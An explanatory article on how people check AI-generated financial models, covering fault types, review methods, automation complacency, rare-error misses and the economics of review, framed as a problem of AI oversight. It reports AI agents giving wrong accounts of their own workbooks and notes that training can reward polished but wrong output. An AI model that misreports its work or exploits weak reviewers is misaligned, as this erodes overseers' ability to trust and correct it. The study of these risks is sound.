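# Human evaluation of AI-generated financial and economic models

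## What financial and economic models are and what checking one involves

A financial model is a calculation, usually in a spreadsheet, that turns data and assumptions into a value, a forecast or a measure of risk. An economic model is a theoretical or statistical account of how people, firms or markets behave, which economists use to explain, estimate or predict. Companies use these models to price acquisitions, banks use them to measure their risks, and governments consult them before changing a tax or a minimum wage.

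Until recently, people built nearly all financial and economic models. Now an AI agent, a system that carries out many-step tasks using tools such as a spreadsheet or a code interpreter, can produce one from a short written request. Ian Schnoor, who runs the Financial Modeling Institute, an accreditation body, dated this change to February 2026 in *How to identify AI errors in financial models* (2026), an article from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW). The expert now receives a finished workbook, perhaps with thousands of formulas that no person wrote, and has to approve it or send it back, often in far less time than it would have taken to build. The value of that approval depends on what can be wrong with a model and how those problems can be found.

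One of four kinds of model that come up often is the three-statement model, which forecasts a company's income statement (revenue, costs and profit), balance sheet (what it owns and owes) and cash flow statement. The textbook chapter *Financial Statement Modelling* describes a usual order of work. The modeller projects revenue and costs from past ratios, then projects items such as unpaid customer bills and stock. Next, the modeller sets debt at whatever amount makes the balance sheet balance, and then derives the cash flow from the income statement and two successive balance sheets. Because the three statements are linked, one missing expense makes the cash balance wrong in every later period.

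A discounted cash flow valuation, or DCF, estimates what a company is worth by adding up the cash it will produce. The modeller first reduces each future amount using a discount rate, the yearly return investors require, because money next year is worth less than money today.

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss a portfolio should exceed only on a stated share of days. If a bank's one-day 99% VaR is 10 million, it should lose more than 10 million on about one trading day in a hundred.

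A regression study uses data to estimate how one quantity changes with another while holding other influences fixed. For example, it might estimate how restaurant employment responds to a higher minimum wage, after accounting for local growth. The estimate and its margin of uncertainty depend on which data and comparison group the researcher chose, and which other influences they held fixed.

### A small valuation and three ways for it to be wrong

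Suppose a company will produce 100 in cash next year, the cash will grow by 2% a year for ever, and the discount rate is 8%. Its value today is 100/1.08 + 102/1.08² + 104.04/1.08³ and so on. Each term is 1.02/1.08 times the one before, so the endless sum collapses to a single division:

value = next year's cash flow / (discount rate − growth rate) = 100 / (0.08 − 0.02) = 1,667

If the growth rate is raised to 3%, the value becomes 100/0.05 = 2,000, which is 20% more, and every formula is still correct. At 4% the value is 2,500, and at 7% it is 10,000. The divisor is the gap between two rates, so each further point of growth raises the value by more than the last.

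Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, warns in his chapter *Closure in Valuation* that no other input can move a DCF as much, and that analysts often use this one to make a valuation fit their biases. He also gives a limit. No company can outgrow its economy for ever, so the perpetual growth rate cannot exceed the economy's. That disposes of 7%. In an economy growing at 4% a year it leaves both 2% and 3% standing. (In practice the formula usually takes over only after some years of separate forecasts, so real valuations react somewhat less violently.)

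A wrong growth rate is a fault of assumption, an input that looks defensible but isn't right. A mechanical fault is an error in a formula, such as a wrong cell reference or a wrong sign. For example, if the formula should be 100/(0.08 − 0.02), typing a plus instead of the minus changes the valuation from about 1,667 to 1,000.

A methodological fault is a wrong procedure carried out correctly. The model has one if the 100 is the cash left for shareholders after the company has paid its lenders, but 8% is the average return that shareholders and lenders together require. If shareholders alone require 11%, the right answer is 100/(0.11 − 0.02) = 1,111, so 1,667 is 50% too high, even though each cell calculates what its builder intended.

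Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) describe a subtler case in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, from a test they set for AI agents. Excel's built-in present-value function valued the company's cash flows as of 31 December 2026, but the task called for a value on 20 July 2027. At a discount rate of 8%, adjusting for those 201 days changes the value by about 4%. The researchers point out that a modeller who skips a step like this adjustment still gets a reasonable-looking number.

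Researchers who study spreadsheets classify errors slightly differently. Panko (2008), in *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors*, distinguishes mechanical slips, errors of logic, and omissions, where the model lacks something it should include. In the terms used here, an omission is usually a methodological fault, such as a valuation that never subtracts the company's debt. Omissions are hard to spot because there is no cell to inspect.

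Panko also reports that some errors are obvious once somebody points them out, while others are hard to prove. In one experiment, team members often ignored their teammates' warnings about the hard-to-prove errors. The difference matters to anyone who has to reject a model, because a reviewer can easily show that a plus sign is misplaced but may fail to convince others that a 3% figure should be 2%, even if the reviewer is right.

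These faults predate AI-generated models. Green, Hand and Zhang (2016), in *Errors and questionable judgments in analysts' DCF models*, examined 120 valuations that US brokers published in 2012 and 2013. They estimated a median of three errors of theory or execution per valuation, plus four questionable economic judgements. Correcting each major error changed the average valuation by between −2% and 14%. So when an expert compares an AI-generated model with ordinary human work, the human work is likely to contain errors too.

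### Reading, rebuilding and waiting

The obvious way to check a model is to read through its formulas, inputs and notes without rebuilding anything. Doing this thoroughly takes a long time. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) cites audits of 25 to 75 hours for spreadsheets of moderate size at one accounting firm. In Panko's own commercial work, a cell-by-cell inspection took a team of three to five people about 50 hours each. The paper adds that cursory testing is common and extensive testing rare. Part of the reason may be that a faulty spreadsheet just shows a different number, whereas a faulty program often crashes.

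Reading a model works best for finding mechanical faults, which sit in a particular cell where a careful person can spot them. A reader can also catch methodological faults if they know the right procedure and the labels are accurate enough to show which procedure the builder used.

*Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements* (2026) discusses the "problem of confidence" in a workbook that comes from someone else, whether a student, a colleague or an AI system. It notes that quick tests, such as setting every input to 0 or 1, reveal certain errors but cannot establish accuracy. In the small valuation, for example, setting growth to zero would not expose the mistaken plus sign, because both the correct and incorrect formulas return 100/0.08 = 1,250.

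Reading a model does not reveal all its faults. Powell, Lawson and Baker (2008), in *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, audited 25 working spreadsheets from five organisations. They knew in advance that they could not tell from the workbook alone whether the builder had framed the problem wrongly, though they thought such errors might be the most consequential. They also found that most of the data was undocumented and that there was no practical way to check it.

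In this study the reviewers could ask the builders about their models. In an earlier one they could not, and they sometimes passed a suspicious formula because they couldn't be sure it was wrong. The reviewer of an AI-generated model is somewhere in between, because the agent will answer questions about its workbook but its answers may be wrong. Schnoor told ICAEW that he had asked an AI tool about links to other files and received a wrong answer, which it withdrew when he objected.

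Reconstructing a model means rebuilding its result independently from the same inputs. Aurigemma and Panko note that for a complex spreadsheet, this may be the only way to get a trustworthy answer to test against. It takes roughly as much work as building the model. Poeltl and colleagues put the hardest of their 101 test tasks at 33 hours for a modeller with at least three years' experience, and a ten-year company forecast with daily figures at about nine hours. These workbooks are not the ones in the inspection studies, so the figures don't show that rebuilding is faster than reading, though both take longer than an afternoon.

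Paying a second builder produces a second number to compare with the first. If the two disagree, at least one model contains a fault, and the builders can trace the difference to the cell or step where their models diverged. This comparison exposes mechanical and methodological faults unless both builders made the same mistake. It doesn't expose faults of assumption, because a second builder given the same 3% growth rate will again get exactly 2,000.

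The second builder could instead choose their own inputs and arrive at 1,667, leaving a gap of 333 that no calculation can settle. *Claude for Excel is Transformative for Basic Spreadsheet Modeling and Analysis* (2026) makes the general point that there may be several "right" models when a problem statement is ambiguous or leaves the modeller to make assumptions. Regression studies are especially prone to this because so much of the work consists of choices.

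The remaining way to check a model is to compare its forecasts with what happens. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other US bank regulators, calls this outcomes analysis and treats it as a separate part of validation, alongside the assessment of a model's design and assumptions. It can expose a fault from any source, because a wrong sign, a wrong procedure and a wrong assumption can all make a forecast less accurate. However, it takes time, and it shows that something is wrong without showing where.

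VaR suits this kind of check better than most models because every trading day brings a new result. Even so, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*, the international standard for banks that use their own risk models, bases a back-test on 250 trading days, about a year. With a correct 99% model, the loss should exceed the VaR figure on two or three of those days. The standard puts a model with up to four such days in a green zone, one with five to nine in an amber zone, and one with ten or more in a red zone.

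A year is a short period for testing rare events. If the days are independent, a correct model has about an 11% chance of landing outside the green zone. If losses exceed a model's stated figure on 2% of days, twice as often as they should, the model still has about a 44% chance of landing in the green zone.

The perpetual valuation is much harder to test against later results. Both versions forecast a cash flow of 100 next year. By the fifth year the forecasts are 108 and 113, a difference that one good or bad year of trading could easily hide, yet the two valuations were 20% apart when someone had to decide. A regression study may never be tested this way, because nobody observes what employment would have been if the minimum wage had not changed.

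### Why this is a problem of AI alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people want. Much of it relies on correction. During training, developers often have people rate a system's outputs and use the ratings to shape its later behaviour. Once the system is in use, people correct it by rejecting bad work. Both methods require people to tell good output from bad. If raters cannot see that 3% should have been 2%, they will reward a polished workbook that gives a value of 2,000 at least as generously as a plain one that gives 1,667, and training will favour polish. This can happen even if the agent does not intend to deceive anyone.

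*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes the general problem as getting a reliable training signal when human supervision is scarce or less capable than the system being supervised. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the natural remedies, better-trained judges and clearer interfaces, will probably not be enough on tasks that are hard to supervise, because human judgement is itself limited. Finance is a useful place to examine that claim because its professionals were already approving one another's workbooks, and missing faults in them, long before AI systems could build them.

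There are four broad views on how people should evaluate AI-generated models. The first is that experts can judge a model by reading it, provided they know how to build one and check it methodically. Sceptics reply that human sign-off, in which a named person formally approves a model and takes responsibility for it, is a weak safeguard. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on putting AI agents to work in companies, warns that compulsory oversight can give false assurance when reviewers are unable to do the checking. Researchers in scalable oversight hold a third view, hoping that experts can judge such work with the help of other AI systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces their field to the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors. The fourth view is that people should judge models by their results, and limit what they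 use a model for until those results are in.

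## The view that experts can judge a model by reading it

Professional modellers have long written their workbooks for other people to read. In *The FAST Standard* (2019), the FAST Standard Organisation sets out design rules drawn from practitioners' experience and compares a workbook to a book, a worksheet to a chapter and a line of calculation to a sentence. ICAEW reviewed seven such methodologies for its *Financial modelling code* (2024), which recommends separating inputs, calculations and results, and arranging the logic from top to bottom and left to right. On this view, a competent reader can trace a model that follows these rules from the first input to the final value, whether a colleague or an AI agent wrote it.

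A reader can click on a result in a workbook and trace it back to the inputs, which isn't possible with a number alone. For FM magazine's *Financial modelling with AI*, a modeller asked the chatbots ChatGPT and Copilot what revenue growth a model needed, and both correctly answered that revenue had to fall by about 52%. The modeller was still dissatisfied, because a reader without modelling skills would not know how to confirm the figure.

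Good layout also reduces how much a reviewer has to read. A monthly forecast over ten years has 120 columns, so 300 rows of calculations make 36,000 formulas. If each row repeats a single formula from left to right, the reviewer has only 300 to read. One reason ICAEW gives for strict consistency is that a reviewer needs to inspect each block of formulas only once.

The view assumes that the reader could have built the model. Schnoor told ICAEW that people cannot get an AI tool to build a good model unless they already know how to build one. His institute's advanced exam tests that skill by giving candidates three years of a company's accounts and four hours to build a three-statement model from scratch.

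### The steps of a professional review

ICAEW's *How to review a spreadsheet* divides a review into five stages, from the workbook's purpose to its individual formulas. Pickard (2024) applies the same stages to auditing in *The auditor's review of management spreadsheets*. ICAEW's June 2026 checklist adds 13 points for AI-generated models.

The reviewer first asks what decision the model will support, because that determines which figures deserve the most time. Pickard notes that auditors under time pressure are often tempted to skip this stage. The reviewer then looks for hidden rows and sheets, and for links to other files. Excel has a "very hidden" setting that keeps a sheet off the ordinary list of hidden sheets, so ICAEW suggests having Excel count the sheets and comparing the total with the visible tabs.

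The reviewer then checks the source data, tracing opening balances to last year's audited accounts, and tax and exchange rates to a reliable outside source. In an AI-generated workbook, they also look for what ICAEW calls "dead numbers", figures typed into a formula where a link to an input should be. If an agent has typed a 25% tax rate into 120 formulas, changing the input to 28% will not change their results.

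The reviewer then asks whether the assumptions are reasonable. ICAEW gives the example of revenue growing by 10% a year, which may be plausible for a year or two but over ten years would mean "over 250% growth". The warning is sound, but revenue would actually be 1.1¹⁰ = 2.59 times its starting level, which is growth of 159%. A committee of spreadsheet specialists developed the guide, and Pickard repeated the figure three years later. Anyone can confirm the error in seconds with a calculator, but they need something to prompt them to check.

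Formula consistency matters more than usual because ICAEW calls AI tools "notorious" for changing formulas partway across a forecast. Such changes would undo the reduction from 36,000 formulas to 300. Excel can do most of this check. One setting displays formulas by relative position, so a formula copied along a row looks identical in every column, and a keyboard shortcut highlights any cell that differs from its neighbours.

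The balance sheet must balance, because what a company owns always equals what it owes plus what belongs to its shareholders. A builder can get around this check with a plug, a number chosen to force the two sides to match. Spotting one takes some judgement, because using debt as the balancing figure is a normal method. A model built that way balances even if a cost is missing, but it will show too little borrowing. The checklist recommends looking for debt balances that wrongly turn negative, and this is one reason to do so.

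In a sensitivity test, the reviewer decides in advance how the result should respond to a change in an input, then makes the change. In the perpetual valuation example, the correct formula gives 1,667 and the faulty version with a plus sign gives 1,000. Raising the discount rate to 9% should lower the value, and it does in both versions, to 1,429 and 909. Raising growth to 3% should increase the value. It rises to 2,000 with the correct formula but falls to 909 with the faulty one, which reveals the mistake.

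Finally, the reviewer estimates the answer by another method. Suppose similar companies sell for 14 to 21 times next year's cash flow. The faulty valuation of 1,000 is only 10 times cash flow, so it looks wrong at once. But 1,667 and 2,000 both fall inside the range, so the reviewer cannot use the estimate to choose between them.

ICAEW says that when a wrong answer would have serious consequences, it may be appropriate for two people to develop the calculation independently and reconcile their answers. This means rebuilding the model, so even the profession's own guidance does not treat reading as always enough. ICAEW also asks reviewers to record exactly which checks they carried out, because people can soon start saying "it's been audited" about a model that a colleague only looked at quickly.

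### The Financial Modeling Institute's survey

Leading modellers consider human review essential. In a 2026 survey of about 30 questions, the Financial Modeling Institute asked its Global Leaders Council, a group of 63 senior figures from 26 countries, whether they would feel confident relying on an AI-generated model for a high-stakes decision without independent human review. According to *Zero Out of 63 Finance Experts Would Trust an AI Model Without Human Review* (2026), an article by the staffing company MAVI, 75% strongly disagreed, 22% disagreed and 3% were neutral.

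Among the respondents, 86% had used AI for modelling tasks in the previous year. Some objected on principle, and one expected to keep disagreeing even as AI-assisted modelling matures. When asked which tasks people should never fully delegate to AI, 90% chose signing off on a model's outputs.

The Council is not a random sample of the profession. Only 29% of its members are practitioners, and most of the others are trainers, consultants and leaders of professional associations, many of whom have a stake in the demand for human modelling skills. The Institute also has a stake in that demand. In *Augmenting Financial Modelling with AI*, a presentation to ICAEW members, Schnoor recommends the Institute's accreditation as preparation for overseeing AI-generated models.

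The survey would show only how much modellers want review, even if every modeller in the world gave the same answers. It did not test how many errors the members could find in a faulty workbook.

The members also disagreed about who should bear primary responsibility when an AI-generated model causes a serious loss. A quarter chose the human modeller, 22% preferred shared accountability, 21% chose the organisation and 19% chose the model's owner or sponsor. Only 13% chose the person who reviewed or approved the model, although nearly all the members insist on having a reviewer.

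### Whether checking is cheaper than building

Reading a model is attractive partly because it promises to take less work than building one. For some calculations it clearly does. Suppose an investment costs 100 and pays 60 at the end of each of the next two years. Its internal rate of return is the discount rate at which those payments are worth exactly what they cost. Finding that rate takes algebra or trial and error, but confirming an answer of 13.07% takes one line:

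60/1.1307 + 60/1.1307² ≈ 100

Many checks in a workbook are similarly local. A reviewer doesn't need to understand the rest of the model to confirm that a formula multiplies taxable profit by the tax rate.

AI saves less time when the reviewer cannot trace a number to its source. In a survey by Hebbia, a company that sells AI tools to finance firms, 71% of respondents said AI had made their research and diligence faster over the past year. But Hebbia also writes in *7 in 10 Finance Teams Say AI Is Faster* that verification reduces the time saved, and that without a trail to a source, the only defensible option is to re-check everything manually.

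Omissions are a more serious problem. Suppose a whole business is worth 1,667, and the workbook subtracts debt of 500 to leave 1,167 for the shareholders. The company also owes 300 to its pension fund, but the agent left this debt out. The shares are worth 867, so the model overstates their value by 35%.

Every formula in this workbook is correct. The balance sheet balances, provided the agent also left out the matching reduction in shareholders' funds, and each sensitivity test moves the value in the expected direction. To find the missing 300, the reviewer has to open the company's accounts and read the notes on pensions, as a careful builder would have done. People learn about a company by building a model of it, and an expert who receives a finished workbook has not gone through that process.

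ICAEW acknowledges that most review tools cannot identify what might be missing from a model. It also warns that reviewers who test formulas in detail find the vast majority correct, so they can become complacent and accept one that merely looks plausible.

Defenders of reading can reply that an expert knows what a model should contain. Schnoor lists 100 questions for checking this, such as whether the company has past losses it can set against future tax, and whether the model includes a revolving credit facility (a loan the company can draw and repay as needed) even if the company does not have one now. Such questions help a reviewer notice what is missing, at least for items that many companies share, but none of the 100 mentions a pension.

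Reading a model may also fail to reveal that its method is unsuitable. The code for a regression study shows which factors the researcher controlled for and which comparison group they used. It may not show the versions an AI agent tried and abandoned, or a better comparison group that the agent never considered. A reviewer could therefore confirm that every line is correct and still have no reason to doubt the result.

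### Rudin's stricter version of the view

Modellers already distrust calculations they cannot read. ICAEW treats program code inside a workbook as a last resort, partly because it can become a black box that users cannot verify. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, proposed more broadly that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an understandable model performs equally well. She defined a black box as a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand, or one whose owner keeps its workings secret.

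Many researchers had hoped to keep the black box and explain it, often with a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin replied that such an explanation must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the original, nobody would need the original. Similarly, an AI agent's written summary of its own workbook may describe a sensible calculation that the formulas do not carry out, so the reviewer still has to read the formulas.

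The usual objection is that simple models predict less accurately, and that wrong predictions also harm people. A bank that insists on a readable credit model might refuse more people who would have repaid. Rudin answered that the trade-off between simplicity and accuracy is often a myth, because simple methods often perform about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised variables.

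Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts have used to predict reoffending. It may draw on more than 130 factors, but a model of three short rules, using only age, sex and past offences, was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. She also argued from theory that such results are to be expected, because if many different models fit the data almost equally well, at least one is likely to be simple enough to understand.

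This answer relies on having outcomes to compare. A lender can test a simple credit model against a complex one by seeing which borrowers repay. Nobody can do the same for the valuation of a single company on the day of its sale, so Rudin's claim is hard to establish there. The objection is also weaker there, since an expert has little reason to approve an unreadable valuation for extra accuracy that nobody can demonstrate.

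Understanding a model is also not enough to determine its inputs. An expert who fully understands the perpetual valuation still has to choose a growth rate.

An AI-generated workbook can meet Rudin's standard even though the AI system that wrote it does not, because its formulas are open to inspection. But the formulas may be too complicated to follow, and Schnoor reports that every AI modelling agent so far has produced some that are needlessly complex. A reviewer who takes the strict view can ask for a simpler workbook, which might take a human builder days but takes an agent very little work. However, Schnoor reports that agents give different answers to the same problem at different times, so the reviewer would have to check the new version from the beginning.

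## The view that human sign-off is a weak safeguard

A methodical review works only if the reviewer is as careful with the fortieth workbook as with the first. Sceptics of human sign-off doubt that people can do this. They accept that many reviewers are competent, but argue that even competent people miss occasional faults in work that is usually right. Most of their evidence comes from outside finance, in fields where people have spent decades supervising machines or searching X-ray images for things that are seldom there.

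### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined process plants in which a computer ran the equipment and a human operator watched for trouble. Designers often wanted to remove operators because they thought people were unreliable. But the designers could not work out how to automate everything, so they left operators an arbitrary collection of tasks, including taking over when something went wrong.

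Automation also removed the practice that operators needed for taking over. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, pointed out that people recall knowledge easily only if they use it often, and that they acquire this kind of knowledge by acting and seeing the results. After months of watching a screen, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Taking over also tends to demand more skill than usual, since something has probably already gone wrong. She noted a concern that operators of her day were relying on skills from years of manual control, which their successors would lack.

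Financial modellers could end up in the same position. If an agent builds all of a firm's routine forecasts, the expert is left with difficult work, such as an acquisition with unusual debt terms, and may not have built a model for a year.

A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a plant operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. The operator can't follow the calculations as fast as the computer performs them, and can only judge whether the results look "acceptable". Bainbridge called this an impossible task. Reviewing a workbook is easier in one respect, because the workbook doesn't change while someone reads it. Given two weeks, a reviewer could trace many of the formulas, but a reviewer with only an afternoon would, much like the operator, mostly have to judge whether the results look acceptable.

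Bainbridge also cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. A classic remedy was to make operators log the readings, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A reviewer can presumably tick off a checklist in the same way.

### Complacency and bias

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments on two related habits. Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely because it usually works, as when a reviewer skims the formulas after thirty clean workbooks. Automation bias means accepting an automated suggestion instead of looking for evidence oneself, as when a reviewer accepts the agent's 3% growth rate without looking up any forecast for the economy.

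Complacency appeared when people had other tasks competing for their attention, as most reviewers do. Both experts and novices showed complacency and bias. Simple practice did not eliminate complacency, and training and instructions did not reliably prevent bias. Teams were also biased, so requiring a second person to sign off may not prevent it.

These findings cast doubt on accreditation as a solution. An exam can establish that a candidate knows how to build a model, but complacency also affects people who have that knowledge. The role of competing tasks suggests that employers could reduce complacency by giving reviewers less other work.

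### Why people miss rare errors

Psychologists who study visual search have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which they call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

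Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect in a working hospital. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a breast-screening service, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a setting where half were cancers. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers in ordinary work and 12% when cancer was common.

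The drop in detection can be steeper for extremely rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer "nothing here", but their ability to tell targets from other items did not consistently get worse. Professionals and novices did not differ significantly. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the misses to lapses in attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

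A more accurate agent can leave a firm with fewer bad models even if reviewers catch a smaller share of them. Suppose the 2005 figures applied to 1,000 workbooks. If 500 were faulty, reviewers would catch 93% of them and miss 35. If 10 were faulty, they would catch 70% and miss 3, which would leave the firm far better off. Better agents can still lead to more bad approvals if they also increase the amount of work. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a review agency halves its error rate while applications triple, so harmful approvals rise by half.

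It is uncertain how far these results apply to financial review. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect in experiments that told participants after every image whether they had been right, and in several of the studies they discuss, the effect disappeared without this feedback. Reviewers of valuations seldom get such feedback, so the laboratory figures may overstate the effect on them. Publication bias may also have inflated the figures, since smaller studies reported larger effects. Still, the effect was large in radiologists' ordinary work, where they rarely learn at once whether they were right.

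A more basic difference is that a mammogram shows the cancer, at least faintly, whereas an omitted item, such as the pension debt, does not appear on the screen at all.

### When a review is worth its cost

Reviewers may also neglect rare errors because looking for them costs more than it saves. Let p be the chance that a model contains a serious error, d the chance that a review finds it, L the loss if nobody does, and c the cost of the review. Without a review, the expected cost is pL. With one it is c + p(1 − d)L, because the firm pays for the review and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses. The second figure is lower when

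p × d × L > c

Suppose a review costs $1,500 and finds 60% of serious errors, and each error that gets through costs $200,000. Then a review pays for itself if p, the probability that a model contains a serious error, is above 1,500/(0.6 × 200,000) = 1.25%.

| Chance of a serious error | Loss if nobody finds it | Expected cost without review | Expected cost with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $200,000 | $10,000 | $5,500 |
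| 1.25% | $200,000 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| 1% | $200,000 | $2,000 | $2,300 |
| 1% | $20 million | $200,000 | $81,500 |

If agents improve until only 1% of their models contain a serious error, a firm that reviews every $200,000 decision loses an average of $300 per review. Skipping the review is then rational, and a reviewer who only glances at the workbook may be responding sensibly to the odds. The low-prevalence effect strengthens the case for skipping it, because reviewers miss more errors when errors are rare. If they find only 40% of them, the error rate above which review is worth its cost rises from 1.25% to about 1.9%.

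With $20 million at risk, however, the same review pays for itself even if only one model in 8,000 contains a serious error. A repeated error can put that much at risk even when no single model is especially important. If an agent makes the same $200,000 tax mistake in 100 workbooks, a reviewer who finds it once can correct all 100. A firm that weighs each review separately will overlook this benefit. The chance of catching repeated errors is a reason to keep reviewing at least a sample of an agent's models, even after reviewing the average model is no longer worth the expense.

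The reviewer's incentives may differ from the firm's. Suppose a careful review takes up evenings that the reviewer values at $300, and the firm pays a bonus for each serious error found. If d is 60%, the bonus must be at least $10,000 to make the effort worthwhile when 5% of models are faulty, and at least $50,000 when 1% are. *Flow-by-Flow* cites a fuller analysis by Bastani and Cachon, who also conclude that keeping supervisors vigilant costs more as AI becomes more accurate.

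A review also costs more when other work is waiting. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer with a queue of work, in which every extra minute on one AI draft delays the rest. If the delay adds another $1,500 to the cost of a review, the threshold doubles to 2.5%. In this model, the reviewer does best to glance at each draft and check only those that look risky enough. That is sensible if faulty drafts look riskier than sound ones. A glance may reveal a broken formula, but it probably won't reveal a growth rate of 3% that should be 2%, because both look plausible.

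*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) considers readers of research papers, who can ignore a paper as well as trust or check it. Checking is better than trusting only if the paper is likely enough to be wrong, and better than ignoring only if it is likely enough to be right. If checking takes enough effort, no paper meets both conditions. Something similar could happen with a financial model that an expert can check only by rebuilding it, because the firm might as well have asked the expert to build it. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

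*Counting the Bandages* (2026) offers some evidence that reviewers respond to these incentives, although its reviewers were AI systems. One Claude model checked drafts by another, and its instructions stated the error rate and the costs. The reviewer checked more as the error rate rose. Almost every review covered either everything or nothing, and the switch came close to the break-even point. Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure, so its misses came from deciding not to look. People do this arithmetic less exactly, and usually nobody tells them the error rate.

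A firm can judge its current reviews without knowing p and d separately, because their product is the share of models in which reviewers find a serious error, which the firm can measure. If that share is 0.6%, each review saves $1,200 on average and costs $1,500, so it looks like a waste of money.

But that count could mean that 1% of the models are faulty and reviewers find 60% of the faults, or that 3% are faulty and reviewers find only 20%. In the second case, a review that found 60% would save $3,600 per model, so the firm should improve its reviews instead of dropping them. The firm cannot tell which case it is in without measuring how many faults its reviewers miss.

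### Green's case against rules that require oversight

Regulators often respond to doubts about an automated system by requiring a person to oversee it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies. He argued that policymakers had assumed, without testing it, that people can do the overseeing. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes him as saying that overseers are "on a tight schedule" and reports that they have many cases to review.

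Green thinks it is harmful to require human oversight of a system that people cannot oversee effectively. The requirement gives the public and officials a false sense of security, so an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm that it could not otherwise have defended. When the algorithm causes harm, blame tends to fall on the front-line worker who was supposed to catch the mistake rather than on those who chose or built the system.

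The argument applies fairly directly to finance. A bank might struggle to justify letting an AI agent set valuations alone. It can more easily justify using the same agent if an expert signs each valuation, even one who has twenty minutes per workbook and almost never changes a figure. The valuations would be nearly the same either way, but with the expert's signature the bank has somebody to hold responsible.

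The claim about legitimacy is harder to establish than the claim about human limits. Testing it would require knowing which systems agencies would have rejected without an oversight rule. A weak review may also be better than none. In the example above, where a 1% chance of error puts $20 million at risk, a review that finds only 20% of errors costs $1,500 and saves $40,000 on average.

However, Green wants institutions to take over the main burden of oversight, rather than simply removing people. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed human oversight works, and the public could review that case before the agency went ahead. Public approval makes little sense for a private company's valuation of a takeover target, but requiring evidence is still reasonable and would oblige a bank to find out what share of errors its reviewers catch.

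### Planted errors and other changes to the job

If competent people fail at the job, employers can change it. Defenders of human review point out that airports have faced the low-prevalence problem for years. Many countries require baggage screening to include Threat Image Projection, which inserts fake images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and tells screeners at once when they have spotted one. Screeners whose monthly scores fall too low must take remedial training.

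In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. Students searched for a letter T among similar shapes, and one display in ten contained a T. When the researchers scattered 50 extra displays with a T among the 250 ordinary ones, the students found more of the real targets and raised hardly any more false alarms. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, planting raised the detection rate for real targets from 68% to about 76%. The researchers concluded that the planted targets helped by making targets seem more common.

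They also list remedies that have done little to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including making searchers wait before answering and showing them the areas they had not yet looked at. Studies disagree about whether a second reader helps. Money may help somewhat. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when rewards were unequal than when they were equal, though rarity still influenced them more than reward did.

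A firm could adapt the method by having a colleague alter a formula in one workbook out of ten before review, record the change and restore the original afterwards. If 1% of the models contain a real error, about 11% of the workbooks a reviewer sees would then be faulty. The firm could also estimate the detection rate, d, because it knows how many errors it planted. A small trial gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers find 12 errors out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. If they find 120 out of 200, the range narrows to 53% to 67%.

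Bainbridge warned against a cruder version of this idea, in which designers deliberately make the computer fail more often to keep operators alert. She wrote that operators would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers that a colleague planted the error, just as airport screeners are told when they spot a fictitious weapon, should avoid most of that loss of trust. To keep operators' skills from fading, Bainbridge suggested letting them run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. The equivalent for a reviewer would be to build an occasional model from scratch.

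The choice of which errors to plant matters a great deal. In the experiment with two targets, a T and an O, some students saw only one of the letters planted. They became better at finding that letter but not the other. If the same holds for workbooks, planting wrong signs and broken references will make reviewers better at finding those errors, but may not help them notice the missing pension debt. The firm would also have to plant omissions and unsuitable methods, which takes more skill than changing a plus to a minus. Wrong assumptions are even harder to plant, because whoever changes a growth rate from 2% to 3% has to be sure that 3% is wrong.

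## The view that experts can judge with the help of other AI systems

A reviewer with one afternoon might do better with help from another AI system. Researchers in scalable oversight study several ways to provide this help, and a single task can illustrate them.

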